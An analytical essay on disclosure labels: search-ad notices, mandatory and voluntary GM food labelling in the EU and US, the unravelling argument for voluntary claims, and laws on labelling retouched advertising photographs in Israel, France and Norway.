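Someone who misses a label may never have learned what it looks like, or may have stopped looking at it. The surveys of search users cannot separate these explanations, but experiments that show people the same notice repeatedly can. In a study published in 2018, Anthony Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes as they viewed computer security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and only partly recovered between days. It fell much less when the warnings' appearance changed.

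The same researchers then followed people for three weeks as they installed phone apps and saw warnings about the access each app requested. People heeded the warnings less and less, but by the end, those whose warnings kept changing in appearance heeded them considerably more than those whose warnings stayed the same. Varying a warning's design can therefore help preserve attention for at least a few weeks, but a legal label has to work for years, and people may get used to the variations in that time.

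Warnings on American cigarette packets changed much more slowly. In 1984 Congress replaced the single health warning with four texts, which manufacturers had to rotate every quarter. It kept those four texts for decades, so a regular smoker would have read them all within about a year and seen them again every year after.

Rotating the text suits a health warning better than a disclosure label. Smoking causes several diseases, so each warning can name a different one, but the label on a search ad always means the same thing. People use it to tell ads from other results at a glance, so it needs to look familiar, as the Groupon figures suggest. The FTC's design principles also call for consistent terms and symbols. When FTC staff replaced "Sponsored" with "Ads" on Google's shopping box to match the other labels on the page, recognition appeared to rise.

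A sponsorship notice that names the sponsor changes from one item to the next but keeps a familiar form. American broadcasters must name the sponsor, but search engines and most social media labels use a standard word.

Users can also come to expect ads in a particular place on the page. In the FTC's test, participants recognised ads in the right-hand column fairly well with the original labels, and clearer labels there made little or no difference. Edelman and Gilchrist interviewed experienced users, most of them with advanced degrees, who thought that all of Google's ads were on the right. They had learned to discount that column, and so they trusted the ads at the top of the main list.

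### Who chooses the design

The FTC's staff wrote in 2002 that search companies needed flexibility in how they disclosed payment, and the staff's general standard has hardly changed since. Google has used coloured panels, a tiny box and a heading that stays visible as the reader scrolls. Influencers have had similar freedom and have used labels such as "collaboration" and "aff link". The rule stayed in force, but how many people noticed the labels depended on the design and wording that companies and influencers chose.

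Companies often make these choices by A/B testing, in which a website shows different designs to different visitors and keeps the one that performs best. Edelman points out that a less conspicuous ad label will do better in such a test because it brings in more clicks, even if no one at the company intends to mislead anybody. In 2012 Google's revenue was more than $25 billion a year, mostly from search ads, so a label that reduced clicks by a quarter could have been extremely expensive. Sahni and Nair's results suggest that clear labels do not always conflict so sharply with revenue, and Google has sometimes made its labels clearer.

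A regulator can prescribe a label's wording, as the Federal Radio Commission did for phonograph records in the 1920s. The FTC came close to a standard wording for infomercials, which are long television advertisements made to look like ordinary programmes, when it sought the label "Paid Advertisement" in cases against them. Edelman and Gilchrist therefore chose that label for their experiment. As of 2012, the FTC had not said whether any particular label was clear enough for search results, and no leading search engine used "Paid Advertisement".

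## Labels that firms avoid or soften: genetically modified food

Food companies have had more options than Google, which could shrink its advertising label but could not sell search ads without one. When a law required them to label genetically modified (GM) ingredients, food companies could change the recipe, stop stocking the product, lobby for milder wording or move the notice off the packet. European firms mostly removed the ingredients, while American firms mostly softened the label.

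A GM crop is a plant whose genes scientists have altered in a laboratory, for example by adding a gene that lets it survive a weedkiller. Farmers have grown GM crops commercially since the 1990s, and the scientific consensus is that there is no good evidence that the food is less healthy. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Mandatory GMO Disclosure* (Adalja, Liaukonytė et al., 2021) cites surveys in which 49% of American adults thought GM food was less healthy and 88% of consumers strongly favoured labelling it. A manufacturer that has to print the label can therefore expect some customers to take it as a warning.

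### Europe: a label with little to label

The EU first required labels on some GM food through its 1997 regulation on novel foods. Under the rules later developed from it, a product generally needed a label only if it still contained modified DNA or protein. Refining removes nearly all of both, so oils and syrups from GM crops usually needed no label.

Two 2003 regulations, which applied from April 2004, closed that gap. Firms had to keep records tracing GM ingredients through the supply chain, and the label depended on those records instead of a laboratory test. FoodNavigator-USA's *GM ingredients on EU labels rare, survey finds* (2004) gives the example that glucose syrup made from the starch of GM maize now needed a label. A spokesperson for European food manufacturers complained that the legislation had gone too far.

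Conventional food needs no label if its GM share is no higher than 0.9%, because traces of GM crops accidentally get into conventional ones during harvest, transport and processing. A statement in the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2004) described the label as "a consumer choice measure" that had nothing to do with safety.

Shoppers had little choice between GM and non-GM food. Even before the stricter rules applied, Choices (2003), an American magazine on farm economics, reported that food labelled as GM was virtually impossible to find in the EU or Japan. Most large European retailers then promised to keep GM ingredients out of their products, according to a Greenpeace survey in GMWatch's *We won't sell it* (2005). The Dutch group Royal Ahold was an exception, with GM ingredients in three to five of its own-brand products. Greenpeace volunteers who checked supermarkets found very few labelled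 products, in a handful of countries. Greenpeace and GMWatch both campaign against GM food, but the European Commission (2008) gave a similar account, reporting that most food and feed businesses in some member states initially refused GM products to avoid having to label them.

A summary published by the European Parliament describes a large foreign food company that stopped selling processed food to the EU. The company blamed the traceability requirements, not a lack of demand. A foreign trade association said many of its members had stopped using GM soybean oil and protein in products they sold in the EU.

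Europeans bought labelled GM food in the shops that stocked it, so retailers probably had more to do with its disappearance than shoppers. GM ingredients are a small part of the price of most processed food, so supermarkets saved little by stocking them, and a single labelled packet could attract protesters.

The EU label is still in force, but few products need it. Food without the label is probably not GM, because hardly any food on the shelf comes from GM crops and the law requires a label on most of what does. Shoppers can therefore avoid GM food without reading labels, but those who would happily buy it have almost nothing to choose from. Shoppers in Canada, where labels are voluntary, also ended up with little choice, though there the scarce option was non-GM food. Gruère, Carter and Farzin (2008), in *What labelling policy for consumer choice?*, concluded that both systems had produced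 very little additional choice, if any.

### Vermont's 28 days

American campaigners tried to get labels state by state. Voters in Washington, Oregon and Colorado rejected ballot measures in 2013 and 2014. Connecticut and Maine passed laws that would take effect only if enough other states did the same, which never happened. Vermont's legislature passed Act 120 without that condition. The Senate vote was 28 to 2, and the governor signed the act in May 2014.

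From 1 July 2016, Vermont's Act 120 required food sold in the state with more than 0.9% GM ingredients by weight to carry the words "produced with genetic engineering" or a close variant. The fine was $1,000 a day for each product, and consumers could sue without showing that a missing label had harmed them. In April 2015, a federal court rejected the Grocery Manufacturers Association's request to block the law.

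Vermont has a small population, but a manufacturer supplying several states from one factory could not easily keep unlabelled packets out of it. In March 2016, General Mills, Kellogg's, Mars, ConAgra and PepsiCo announced that they would label nationwide. Most did so quietly. According to Adalja and colleagues, the labels were inconspicuous, the firms did not widely publicise them, and few people outside Vermont knew about them.

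Other firms changed their recipes, which affected sugar prices. Almost all American sugar beets are GM and sugar cane is not, but the refined sugar from the two plants is chemically identical. *Impacts of Mandatory GE Food Labeling* (Carter and Schaefer, 2018) found that between 2008 and 2015 the prices of refined beet and cane sugar never differed by more than 2 cents a pound. In 2016 the gap reached 7.9 cents, or 27%, after companies such as Hershey and Campbell Soup announced a switch to cane. In May 2016, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) let in an extra 200,000 tons of raw cane sugar, according to DTN's *GMOs* (2016).

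Carter and Schaefer's tests indicated that the old relationship between the two prices broke down in May or July 2016. They estimated that the labelling laws lowered the price of beet sugar by about 13%, which cost processors around $400 million in the following year, and raised the price of cane sugar by about 1%, which earned refiners an extra $40 million. The estimate assumes that the old link between American and world sugar prices would otherwise have continued. Even so, the beet growers' customers had stopped buying an ingredient identical to cane sugar before anyone could know how shoppers would react to the label.

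Congress overrode Vermont's labelling law 28 days after it took effect. The National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard, which President Obama signed in July 2016, abolished state labelling requirements and required USDA to write a national standard. The food industry had wanted a voluntary national label, but a bill to create one had failed in the Senate that March. USDA issued its rule in late 2018, and compliance became mandatory on 1 January 2022.

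Firms did not go back to beet sugar after the law changed, and the price gap remained when Carter and Schaefer's data ended in December 2017. They suggest that a company returning to GM ingredients would save very little money, would be telling its customers that quality had gone down, and might provoke campaigners. Firms can therefore keep avoiding an ingredient after the label that led them to drop it is gone.

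### The word, the code and the exemption

The federal rule differs from Act 120 in three main ways, and each makes shoppers less likely to see the label or be worried by it.

One way to soften a label is to use a less familiar word. Most countries' notices combine some of the words "genetic", "modified" and "organism" (Howell, Newcomb and colleagues, 2025, *Shaping Consumer Perceptions of Genetically Modified Foods*). The American rule introduced "bioengineered", officially to reduce confusion. But years of campaigns and ballot measures had taught Americans to look for "GMO" (genetically modified organism), and the voluntary marks on rival products still say "non-GMO". Shoppers therefore have to know that "bioengineered" on one packet means the opposite of "non-GMO" on another.

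Manufacturers can disclose with a sentence on the packet, a round symbol, an invitation to send a text message, or a QR code that opens a web page when scanned with a phone. A shopper comparing ten kinds of crackers would have to scan up to ten codes, with a working phone and a signal. Congress expected problems with digital links and ordered a study, which found that many shoppers would have technical difficulties using them. USDA responded by adding the text message option. There is less evidence on whether the form of the notice changes what people will pay, but *Signaling impacts of GMO labeling on fruit and vegetable demand* cites research suggesting that it does.

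The exemption for highly refined ingredients removed the most labels. USDA decided that a food was not bioengineered if the modified genetic material in it was undetectable. Corn syrup, soybean oil and beet sugar can therefore be exempt, although they come from some of the most widely grown GM crops. This left soft drinks, sweets and cooking oil largely outside the law. The EU had closed the same gap in its own rules in 2003.

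In 2020 a group of retailers and consumer organisations, including the grocery chain Natural Grocers, sued over all of these devices. Covington's *Ninth Circuit Invalidates USDA's Exemption for Highly Refined Foods* (2025) describes the 2022 district court ruling, which rejected most of the claims but found a defect in the digital disclosure options. The court sent those options back to USDA but left them in force, so nothing changed in the shops. Both sides appealed, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Provisions of USDA's Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rule*.

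The appeal court's opinion in *Natural Grocers v. Brooke Rollins*, written by Judge Collins and issued on 31 October 2025, upheld the word "bioengineered" but rejected the exemption for refined foods as a legal error. The district court decided the remedy on 3 August 2026. Begley and Schultz (2026) explain in *Court Sets January 1, 2028 Deadline* that the exemption, the QR code option and the text message option will all lapse on 1 January 2028. The court refused the government's request for another year for the digital options. USDA planned to propose a new definition of bioengineered food in the summer of 2026 and new rules on digital disclosure in spring 2027, so it could still soften the label in some other way.

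Center for Food Safety's *Federal Court Sides with the Public's Right to Know* (2026), written from the plaintiffs' side, called the decision a major victory. The decision may also make the label nearly universal. Inklebarger (2026) gives the expected share in the headline *Roughly 80% of US food products will be labeled GMO by 2028*. If 80% of products need the label, even a perfectly accurate one can provide at most 0.72 bits of information per product, and marking the other 20% would provide the same information with a quarter as many labels. The exemption made the label misleading to anyone who took its absence as a sign that a food had no GM origin. Without the exemption, a shopper will learn little from seeing the label, because most products will have it, but a lot from its absence.

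### Do the labels frighten shoppers or reassure them?

Opponents of mandatory labels, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, feared that labels would stigmatise a safe technology, because people might assume that a government would require a notice only for something harmful. Supporters replied that a plain notice gives people a sense of control and that secrecy is what makes them suspicious.

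Surveys and laboratory studies mostly favour the first view. According to reviews that Adalja and colleagues cite, people say they would pay over 40% more, on average, for the non-GM version of a food. But people answering a survey spend no money, and the question draws their attention to genetic modification. Because of Vermont's law, researchers could observe people who saw the label in a shop.

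Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, compared Vermonters with other Americans before and after the labels appeared, using 7,871 survey responses from five rounds between March 2014 and March 2017. Their main result, that labelling reduced opposition to GM food by 19%, would support the reassuring view, but it is fragile.

The surveys used different questions. In Vermont, telephone interviewers asked whether people supported or opposed GM ingredients in the food supply, on a scale from 1 to 5. Elsewhere, people rated online how worried they were that GM food was a health hazard, also from 1 to 5. The researchers reasoned that this difference would cancel out because each place kept the same question throughout. They measured how much the gap between Vermont's scores and those elsewhere narrowed after the labels appeared.

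| Survey | Vermont: opposition | Rest of the US: concern | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 0.55 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 | 0.44 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| Labels appear | | | |
| November 2016 | 3.47 | 3.36 | 0.11 |
| March 2017 | 3.72 | 3.19 | 0.53 |

Averaged over the survey rounds, the gap shrank by 0.28 points, or about 7% of Vermont's earlier score. The 19% figure comes from a model that lets opinion in each place follow its own trend. Because opposition in Vermont had been rising before the labels, the model compares later answers with a level that keeps rising, which about doubles the estimated fall, to 0.59 points. But by March 2017 the gap was 0.53 points, almost exactly what it had been three years earlier. Most of the measured effect comes from a peak just before the labels appeared and a dip a few months after.

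Publicity is a plausible cause of the peak in opposition. Kolodinsky and Lusk argue that there were no campaigns to sway opinion, because Vermont's legislators passed the law without a public vote. But Adalja and colleagues, who interviewed leaders of a coalition that had campaigned there, describe local activism, state information campaigns and public consultations before the law took effect. Google searches for "GMO" in Vermont peaked in July 2016. If the campaign raised opposition, opposition could have fallen after the campaign won, regardless of the labels.

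Lusk was cautious about his headline figure and titled a blog post *Our result does NOT suggest people will suddenly support GMOs*. Wallheimer, a writer at Purdue University, reports that Lusk guessed people might relax when they saw the notice on a brand they already trusted.

Sales figures don't depend on what people say in surveys. Grow's *The Food Label Effect* describes a study by the economist Andrew Stevens and colleagues, who used 260 weeks of scanner data from about 200 stores in Vermont, Oregon and Washington. They chose soups from a manufacturer that had put the same GM label on its products in all three states months before Act 120 took effect. In July 2016, sales of those soups in Vermont fell 5.9% relative to the other two states. Sales of organic food rose 1.7%, and sales of food labelled non-GMO rose 2.5%. After the law lapsed, the organic and non-GMO gains disappeared, and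 sales of the GM soups recovered.

Shoppers in Oregon and Washington saw the same label on the same soup, so the label alone cannot explain the fall. The difference was a month of news about the law. This supports the stigma argument, but the stigma came largely from attention to the subject and faded when the attention did.

Adalja and colleagues similarly found no measurable change in demand for breakfast cereal when Kellogg's, General Mills and Post began to print GM labels. Sales of non-GMO cereal had risen earlier, while legislators and campaigners were arguing over labels. After Vermont's House passed its labelling bill in May 2013, the non-GMO share of cereal sales there grew by about 1.6 percentage points more than in a comparison group built from counties in Maine. Nationally, new non-GMO cereals sold better in places and months with more searches for "GMO". That interest was associated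 with about a third of their early market share, and with 54% at the peaks of legislative activity.

The cereal result could mean that shoppers who cared had already switched, or that few noticed such an inconspicuous label. An experiment with college students suggests a third possibility, that people who dislike GM food do not always avoid it. In *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection*, even participants who thought GM food dangerous and had noticed the label still chose the labelled products. But the students only reported what they would pick and did not have to pay for it.

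This evidence suggests that small printed labels did little to frighten or reassure American shoppers. Firms still had a reason to fight labels, because the public argument over them did affect sales, at least for a time. The most expensive reaction came from manufacturers, who switched to cane sugar because of how they expected shoppers to react.

### Europe removes the label from some edited plants

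In June 2026 the EU narrowed the scope of its GM label for the first time since 2003, through Regulation 2026/1388. The law divides plants made with new genomic techniques (NGTs) into two categories (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*). NGTs are methods such as CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen point so that scientists can make a small, precise change without necessarily adding a gene from another species.

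An NGT-1 plant has a limited number of genetic changes, all of kinds that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once regulators have checked this, the law treats the plant as conventional, and food made from it needs no GM label. Plants with more extensive changes are NGT-2 and stay under the existing GM rules, including the label. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants* reports that, at Parliament's request, plants edited to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot be NGT-1, however small the change.

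The law applies from two years after it enters into force, so in December 2026 food from edited plants still needs the old label. Many of the retailers whose caution kept GM food off the shelves opposed the change. GMWatch reports that food retailers asked Parliament to return to its earlier position of mandatory labelling for all NGT products. Mandatory labelling helps supermarkets that promise GM-free food, because without labels or traceability they must pay to establish the origin of their ingredients themselves.

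Parliament's announcement described the law as a shift towards regulating plants by their final genetic make-up, not by how they were made. A label that discloses a production method is hard to keep under that approach. If breeding could have produced the same change, a laboratory may also be unable to tell an edited plant from a bred one, so a mandatory label would depend entirely on records. The EU accepted that dependence for glucose syrup in 2003 but not for edited wheat in 2026, probably for political reasons. Supporters of the new techniques, including farmers' representatives, wanted drought-resistant and disease-resistant crops, and could point to competitors abroad who already had them.

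### Opposite claims

Shoppers who want to avoid edited wheat will have to look for a voluntary label saying that a feature is absent. Such labels already fill gaps in the European rules, which don't require a GM label on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate GM feed. According to FoodNavigator's *Non-GMO labels are on the rise in Europe*, German producers therefore label products "Ohne Gentechnik" ("without genetic engineering"), a claim that appeared on a fifth of new egg products in the country. The discount chain Aldi and the supermarket group Rewe had demanded non-GM eggs and poultry from their suppliers.

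*Want to Avoid GM Foods?*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues that labels saying a food has no GM ingredients serve buyers better than a mandatory notice on food that does. Hardly anyone seeks out GM food, so the people who use the information are those trying to avoid it, and they need a list of foods without it.

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave a more general reason to doubt that mandatory labels are necessary. Suppose products vary in quality evenly from 0 to 100. Buyers cannot see the quality, but sellers can prove it free of charge, and each product's price equals the quality that buyers expect. If no seller discloses anything, every product sells for 50, so any seller with quality above 50 gains by proving it. Once they do, buyers know that the remaining products average 25, so sellers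 above 25 also disclose, and so on. In the end, only the worst seller has nothing to gain from disclosure, and buyers correctly take nondisclosure as a sign of low quality. Economists call this unravelling.

The result depends on proof being cheap. Suppose proof costs c. Once all better sellers have disclosed, a seller of quality x can stay silent and receive x/2, the average quality of the remaining products, or disclose and keep x − c. Disclosing pays only if x − c is greater than x/2, that is, if x is greater than 2c. If proof costs 10, sellers below 20 stay silent, and if it costs 50, nobody discloses.

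Buyers must also notice that a product carries no claim, and suspect the worst. Sellers must know the facts about their own product, and false claims must be rare or easy to expose. Buyers must agree on which facts make a product better, although this is less of a problem for GM food, since many people avoid it and few seek it out.

### Testing the argument on the Non-GMO Project

The Non-GMO Project, an American nonprofit, began verifying products in 2010. It traces ingredients, checks that suppliers keep GM and other crops apart, and uses laboratory tests, with the same 0.9% threshold as Vermont and the EU. By 2021 more than 60,000 products carried its mark. Sellers who could make this favorable claim did so at their own expense, and third-party verification made it believable.

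Breakfast cereal gives a rough idea of how much shoppers could learn from an unmarked packet. In the states without labelling campaigns, cereals with the mark made up 2.1% of the volume sold between 2012 and 2017, and GM cereals from the three largest companies made up 85.1%. Adalja and colleagues could not establish whether the rest were GM. A shopper who assumed that every unmarked cereal was GM would have been right at least 87% of the time. That assumption was sound, but barely better than guessing GM without looking at the packet, which would have been right at least 85% of the time. The absence of the mark therefore added little, and almost all the information came from the few packets that carried it.

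Demand did not change when mandatory labels arrived, which fits the theory. If buyers already assumed that an unmarked box was GM, printing "GM" on it should make no difference. Adalja and colleagues draw roughly this conclusion and suggest that voluntary labels may be enough.

The rise in sales during the political campaigns fits the Grossman–Milgrom argument less well, because that argument assumes buyers are suspicious from the start. Many shoppers seem not to have thought about GM ingredients until a campaign brought them up, and before that they drew no conclusion from a missing mark. Voluntary marks served people who already knew what to look for, and the campaigns for a mandatory label helped teach the others.

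Claims that a product is not genetically modified (GM) can also mislead without being false. Salt has no genes, so every brand of salt could truthfully carry a non-GMO label. If only one does, shoppers may conclude that the others are GM. That inference is unreliable because an unlabeled product may contain GM ingredients, may be free of them but unverified, or may belong to a category to which the question doesn't apply.

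### Testing it on "live"

"Live" is a cheaper claim than "non-GMO". A broadcaster can make it by saying one word, and the audience usually cannot check.

The argument works well for music on the radio. A station with a band in the studio has every reason to mention it, so even without a mandatory notice, listeners can assume an unannounced song is a record. The FCC dropped most of its rule on recorded sound in 1956 without leaving music listeners much worse informed.

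Unravelling needs an audience that suspects the worst when nothing is disclosed. With speech, that inference fails because most listeners presumably assume that a presenter chatting between songs is in the studio. A station that records the links in advance gains by not saying so, and a station whose presenter is in the studio has little to gain by announcing what listeners already believe.

False claims are the other weak point. Presenters can show that a programme is live by doing something impossible in a recording, such as answering a listener's call. Yet Salem kept the word "live" in the title of *HealthLine Live* when it broadcast recordings. The Non-GMO Project can send a sample of corn to a laboratory, but a listener who suspects a recording can often do no more than ring the studio.

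## Labels nobody can check: retouched photographs

A reader who suspects that software slimmed the model in a perfume advertisement has even less evidence than a radio listener who doubts that a programme is live. A thin model, a flattering lens or editing can each produce the same picture. The original file would show whether the picture was edited, but the photographer, the advertising agency or the brand keeps it.

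Israel, France and Norway require a label on some retouched advertisements. All three governments gave health reasons, hoping that fewer people, especially young ones, would compare themselves with bodies that do not exist. These laws are a good test of how disclosure labels fare when neither regulators nor competitors can easily see that one is missing.

### The three laws

Israel's law began as a bill to ban advertisers from using software to make people look thinner. In June 2010, a committee of ministers backed the bill on condition that advertisers could still alter pictures if they disclosed it (Los Angeles Times, 2010). The bill then lost its penalties. According to Gutreich's *Implementation and Enforcement of the Law for Restricting Weight* (2017), a review for the research centre of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, a right to bring class actions replaced the fines in the first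 draft, and the final text dropped that right too.

The Knesset passed the law in March 2012, and it took effect in January 2013. An advertisement aimed at the Israeli public needs a notice if someone has edited a person's image to reduce body measurements. The Law Library of Congress' *A Matter of Size* (2012) reports that the notice must cover at least 7% of the advertisement. On a magazine page of 21 by 28 centimetres, that is about 41 square centimetres, slightly smaller than a credit card. The law also requires models to prove with a recent doctor's certificate that they are not underweight, which for adults means a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of at least 18.5.

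A French health act of January 2016, put into practice by decree from 1 October 2017, requires commercial photographs to carry the words "Photographie retouchée" if software has slimmed or thickened a model's silhouette. According to Lewis Silkin's *Voulez-vous retoucher moi* (2017), the rule applies to all visual marketing, including print, websites and email. The words must be legible and clearly distinct from the advertising message, according to Mondaq's *Retouched photo disclaimer becomes mandatory* (2017). French Business Law's reprint of the Mondaq article gives the fine as €37,500, or up to 30% of the advertising expenditure. The 30% limit exceeds €37,500 once a campaign costs more than €125,000, so an advertiser that spent €2 million could face a fine of €600,000.

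A 2023 French law extended the idea to influencers' promotional posts. It required labels on retouched images of faces and bodies, and separate labels on AI-generated ones. France revised the law after the European Commission objected that parts of it conflicted with EU rules.

Norway's rule has applied since 1 July 2022 and is the broadest of the three. It covers any change to a person's body shape, size or skin in an advertisement, including changes made by a phone filter. The Norwegian Consumer Authority, which enforces the rule, supplies a standard label that covers about 7% of the image and normally sits in the top left corner. In a film, the label stays on screen throughout, even when the retouched person is not in the shot. The label includes the Norwegian word for advertisement, so influencers who use it don't need a separate notice that a post is paid for. Agencies, publishers and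 broadcasters that help show an unlabelled advertisement can be liable along with the advertiser.

European law influenced how Norway justified its rule. Norway is outside the EU but follows most of its market rules, including a directive on unfair commercial practices from which national laws may not deviate. The government's consultation paper, *Høringsnotat om endringer i markedsføringsloven*, notes that the directive covers only practices that could harm consumers' economic interests, so states may still regulate for ethical or moral reasons. A label meant to relieve pressure about appearance therefore had a better chance of being allowed than one meant to stop shoppers from overpaying for face cream, which might have clashed with EU law.

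### Where retouching begins

Editors adjust nearly every photograph before publishing it, if only by cropping it or correcting the colour. A rule covering every adjustment would put a label on almost every picture, so each legislature had to choose a threshold. The table applies the three laws to four common edits.

| Edit to a person's photograph in an advertisement | Israel | France | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
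| Narrowing the waist | Label | Label | Label |
| Adding bulk to thin arms | No label | Label | Label |
| Removing one pimple | No label | No label | Label |
| Brightening the whole picture | No label | No label | Usually no label |

Israel's threshold reflects its concern with thinness, so making an underweight model look healthier needs no notice there, although the picture is just as false. The Israeli and French laws also refer to the purpose of the edit. A retoucher who corrects wide-angle stretching at the edge of a picture makes a body narrower, but arguably not for the purpose either law covers.

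Norway's threshold does not depend on purpose or size, but it still required a long list of examples. A photograph needs a label if a retoucher straightens a model's teeth, thickens their hair or removes a scar, but not if the retoucher whitens the teeth, darkens the hair or wipes yogurt off the chin. Changes made before the photograph is taken are also exempt, so an advertisement for foundation needs a label if a retoucher smooths the model's skin, but not if a make-up artist does.

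Even changes to brightness and colour can need a label. Making a person's skin look more tanned needs one, and increasing the saturation of the whole picture can have much the same effect. The regulator decides such cases by the extent of the editing and by whether it is likely to make people feel worse about their bodies.

The choice of threshold affects how much a reader can learn from a label. Suppose that retouchers clean up the skin in 90 of every 100 advertising photographs of people and also narrow the body in 30 of those 90, and that every advertiser obeys the law. A label required only for narrowed bodies would mark exactly those 30. Norway's label would appear on all 90, so a labeled photograph would have a one-in-three chance of showing a narrowed body, compared with 30% for all 100 photographs. A reader would learn more from a missing label, since none of the ten unlabeled photographs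 would show an altered body. But a label limited to narrowed bodies makes sense only if advertisers apply it honestly, because a reader cannot tell a thinned waist from a naturally thin one.

Norway's rule also has a gap that image generators have made more important. Forbrukertilsynet's *Årsrapport 2023* (2024), the consumer authority's annual report, concluded that the labelling duty does not cover AI-generated people, although other provisions of the marketing law may apply. The duty concerns alterations, and an invented person has no original body to alter. An advertiser must therefore add a label if it removes a real model's pimple, but not, under this rule, if it replaces the model with a flawless synthetic woman. The trade publication Kom24 has reported that Norway's political parties disagree about whether to require labels on AI advertising.

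All three laws apply to advertising, so a magazine generally doesn't have to label a photograph of a digitally slimmed celebrity in its own fashion pages. Readers who have learned to look for the label on advertisements could wrongly assume that an unlabeled fashion photograph wasn't retouched.

### Enforcement

Four years after Israel's law took effect, nobody was in charge of enforcing it. Gutreich asked the Ministry of Economy and Industry, which was legally responsible, and learned that it had never appointed anyone to enforce the law. The ministry argued that a law about weight and illness should be handled elsewhere. The Ministry of Health replied that enforcement was a commercial matter and not its job either.

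Law students in Herzliya looked through the websites and catalogues of dozens of clothing companies that advertised in Israel. They found one retouching notice, in small letters at the bottom of a website, and it did not meet the law's requirements. The Yediot Aharonot newspaper group found none when it sampled its own publications. The chief executive of the Jerusalem Post group said advertisements with such a notice were rare.

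These checks suggest that coverage was extremely low, but they cannot measure it. Counting labels gives the share of all advertisements that carry one, which is the base rate of retouching multiplied by coverage. One label in 100 advertisements could mean that only one advertisement needed a label, or that 50 did and 49 broke the law. Gutreich likewise notes that the lack of a notice on a single picture does not show whether anyone reduced the model's measurements. Upload tests avoid this problem for AI labels, but an auditor of fashion advertisements would have to start with the original photographs.

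Public complaints were little help in finding violations. The Ministry of Economy had received none. Israel's commercial broadcasting regulator received 11, about seven advertisements. It checked the models' medical certificates or whether anyone had edited the images, and decided that all seven advertisements complied. Officials could check compliance, because agencies must keep the original photographs until the time limit for lawsuits expires, and comparing an original with the published version would take minutes. But they would need to know which of thousands of pictures to ask about.

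Norway partly addresses this problem by requiring advertisers to prove that an image was not retouched if the authority suspects it was. The authority advises firms to save their original files as evidence. It can also impose financial penalties, but according to Kom24 it carried out only two inspections in just over three years and punished nobody. PetaPixel's *Not Disclosing That a Photo Was Retouched is Now Illegal in Norway* (2021) had predicted that enforcement would be the biggest hurdle. CORQ's *Norwegian law says edited adverts must be flagged*, an article for the influencer marketing trade, found that very little seemed to have changed. It also noted that influencers have a reason to stay silent, since admitting to edited skin in a foundation advertisement could damage their credibility.

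The same authority has been much more active against offences it can see. In 2023 it wrote to 34 cosmetic clinics whose social media advertising could add to pressure on children about their appearance, and all had complied by the end of the year. It also inspected electricity companies' marketing that year, found breaches at all 19 companies it followed up, and issued orders backed by fines against 14. In its report for that year, it said of retouching only that it would look further into tools for detecting edits. The section on body pressure in Forbrukertilsynet's *Årsrapport 2025* describes action against three more clinics and none over retouching labels.

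The comparison is imperfect, because electricity was the authority's most demanding area in 2023 and misleading prices cost households money. But the clinics and the retouched advertisements raised the same concern about young people's bodies. An official can see on a phone that a clinic is promoting lip injections to teenagers, but can only suspect that smooth skin in an advertisement has been retouched.

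France has the heaviest fines of the three countries, but there seems to be no published evaluation of its rule and no widely reported case of an advertiser paying a fine. The consumer-protection agency may have made checks that the press didn't report. High fines do little to deter an advertiser who thinks nobody will ask for the original photograph.

Israeli politicians have tried to add penalties. Adi Barkan, the fashion photographer who campaigned for the law, told The Business of Fashion that its problem was the lack of punishment. In 2016 Nurit Koren and 42 other members of the Knesset introduced a bill with fines, a right to compensation and a year of online publicity for offenders. It left open which ministry should enforce these measures. A later bill, published by the Knesset, would also have required the minister to report the number of checks, indictments and convictions every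 year from January 2024, which would have produced the figures that Gutreich could not find.

National borders weaken these rules further. The Norwegian guideline covers foreign advertisers who target Norwegian consumers, but the authority would have to pursue them abroad. Denmark's Social Democratic government first proposed a similar label in October 2022, and the idea returned in a 2024 bill, Folketinget's *Lovforslag nr. L 26*. The bill acknowledges that the EU's country-of-origin principle applies, under which an online business generally answers to the law of the EU country where it is based. Danish readers would therefore still see unlabelled pictures from Swedish or German influencers.

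### Do the labels protect anyone?

The poor compliance would be a serious loss if the labels protected young people. Experts on eating disorders welcomed Israel's law when it passed. Cynthia Bulik of the University of North Carolina saw "no downsides" to letting women know that the bodies in such pictures were not real. B. Timothy Walsh, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, thought the law might reduce unhealthy dieting, but warned that researchers know little about who will develop an eating disorder.

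The psychologists Marika Tiggemann, Amy Slater, Belinda Bury and their colleagues in Australia tested the idea in a series of experiments. They typically showed young women fashion advertisements with thin models, some with a label and some without, and asked them how satisfied they were with their bodies. An early experiment found that labels helped, but later ones mostly found no benefit. One kind of label, which named the altered part of the body, increased dissatisfaction among women who often compared their looks with other people's. Eye tracking showed that the label drew viewers' eyes to the part it named, which may explain the effect. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments, also found little sign that labels protect body image.

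A label can fail even when users notice, understand and believe it, as in Clark and Lewandowsky's deepfake experiments. Comparing oneself with a beautiful body may depend even less on believing the photograph is real. A woman can know that software lengthened a model's legs and still wish hers looked like that.

Gutreich's review cites two more reasons to doubt the labels. They compete with the eye-catching pictures beside them, and they disclose only that a picture was edited, whereas tobacco warnings name a danger. The legal scholars Galya Hildesheimer and Hemda Gur-Arie objected that the altered body remains on display as the ideal, and that an official notice next to it could even make the alteration seem legitimate.

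These results count against the label as a health measure. Readers who see "Photographie retouchée" still learn something true about the picture. But the lawmakers wanted better health, and health ministries have little reason to defend a label that doesn't make people feel better.

### News photographs

News publications credit a composite or heavily edited image as a "photo illustration", a practice they adopted without any law requiring it. The credit usually appears in small type beside the picture or on the contents page. It has survived for decades, partly because it is so little trouble for publishers. They decide when a picture needs it, and few readers know exactly what it means.

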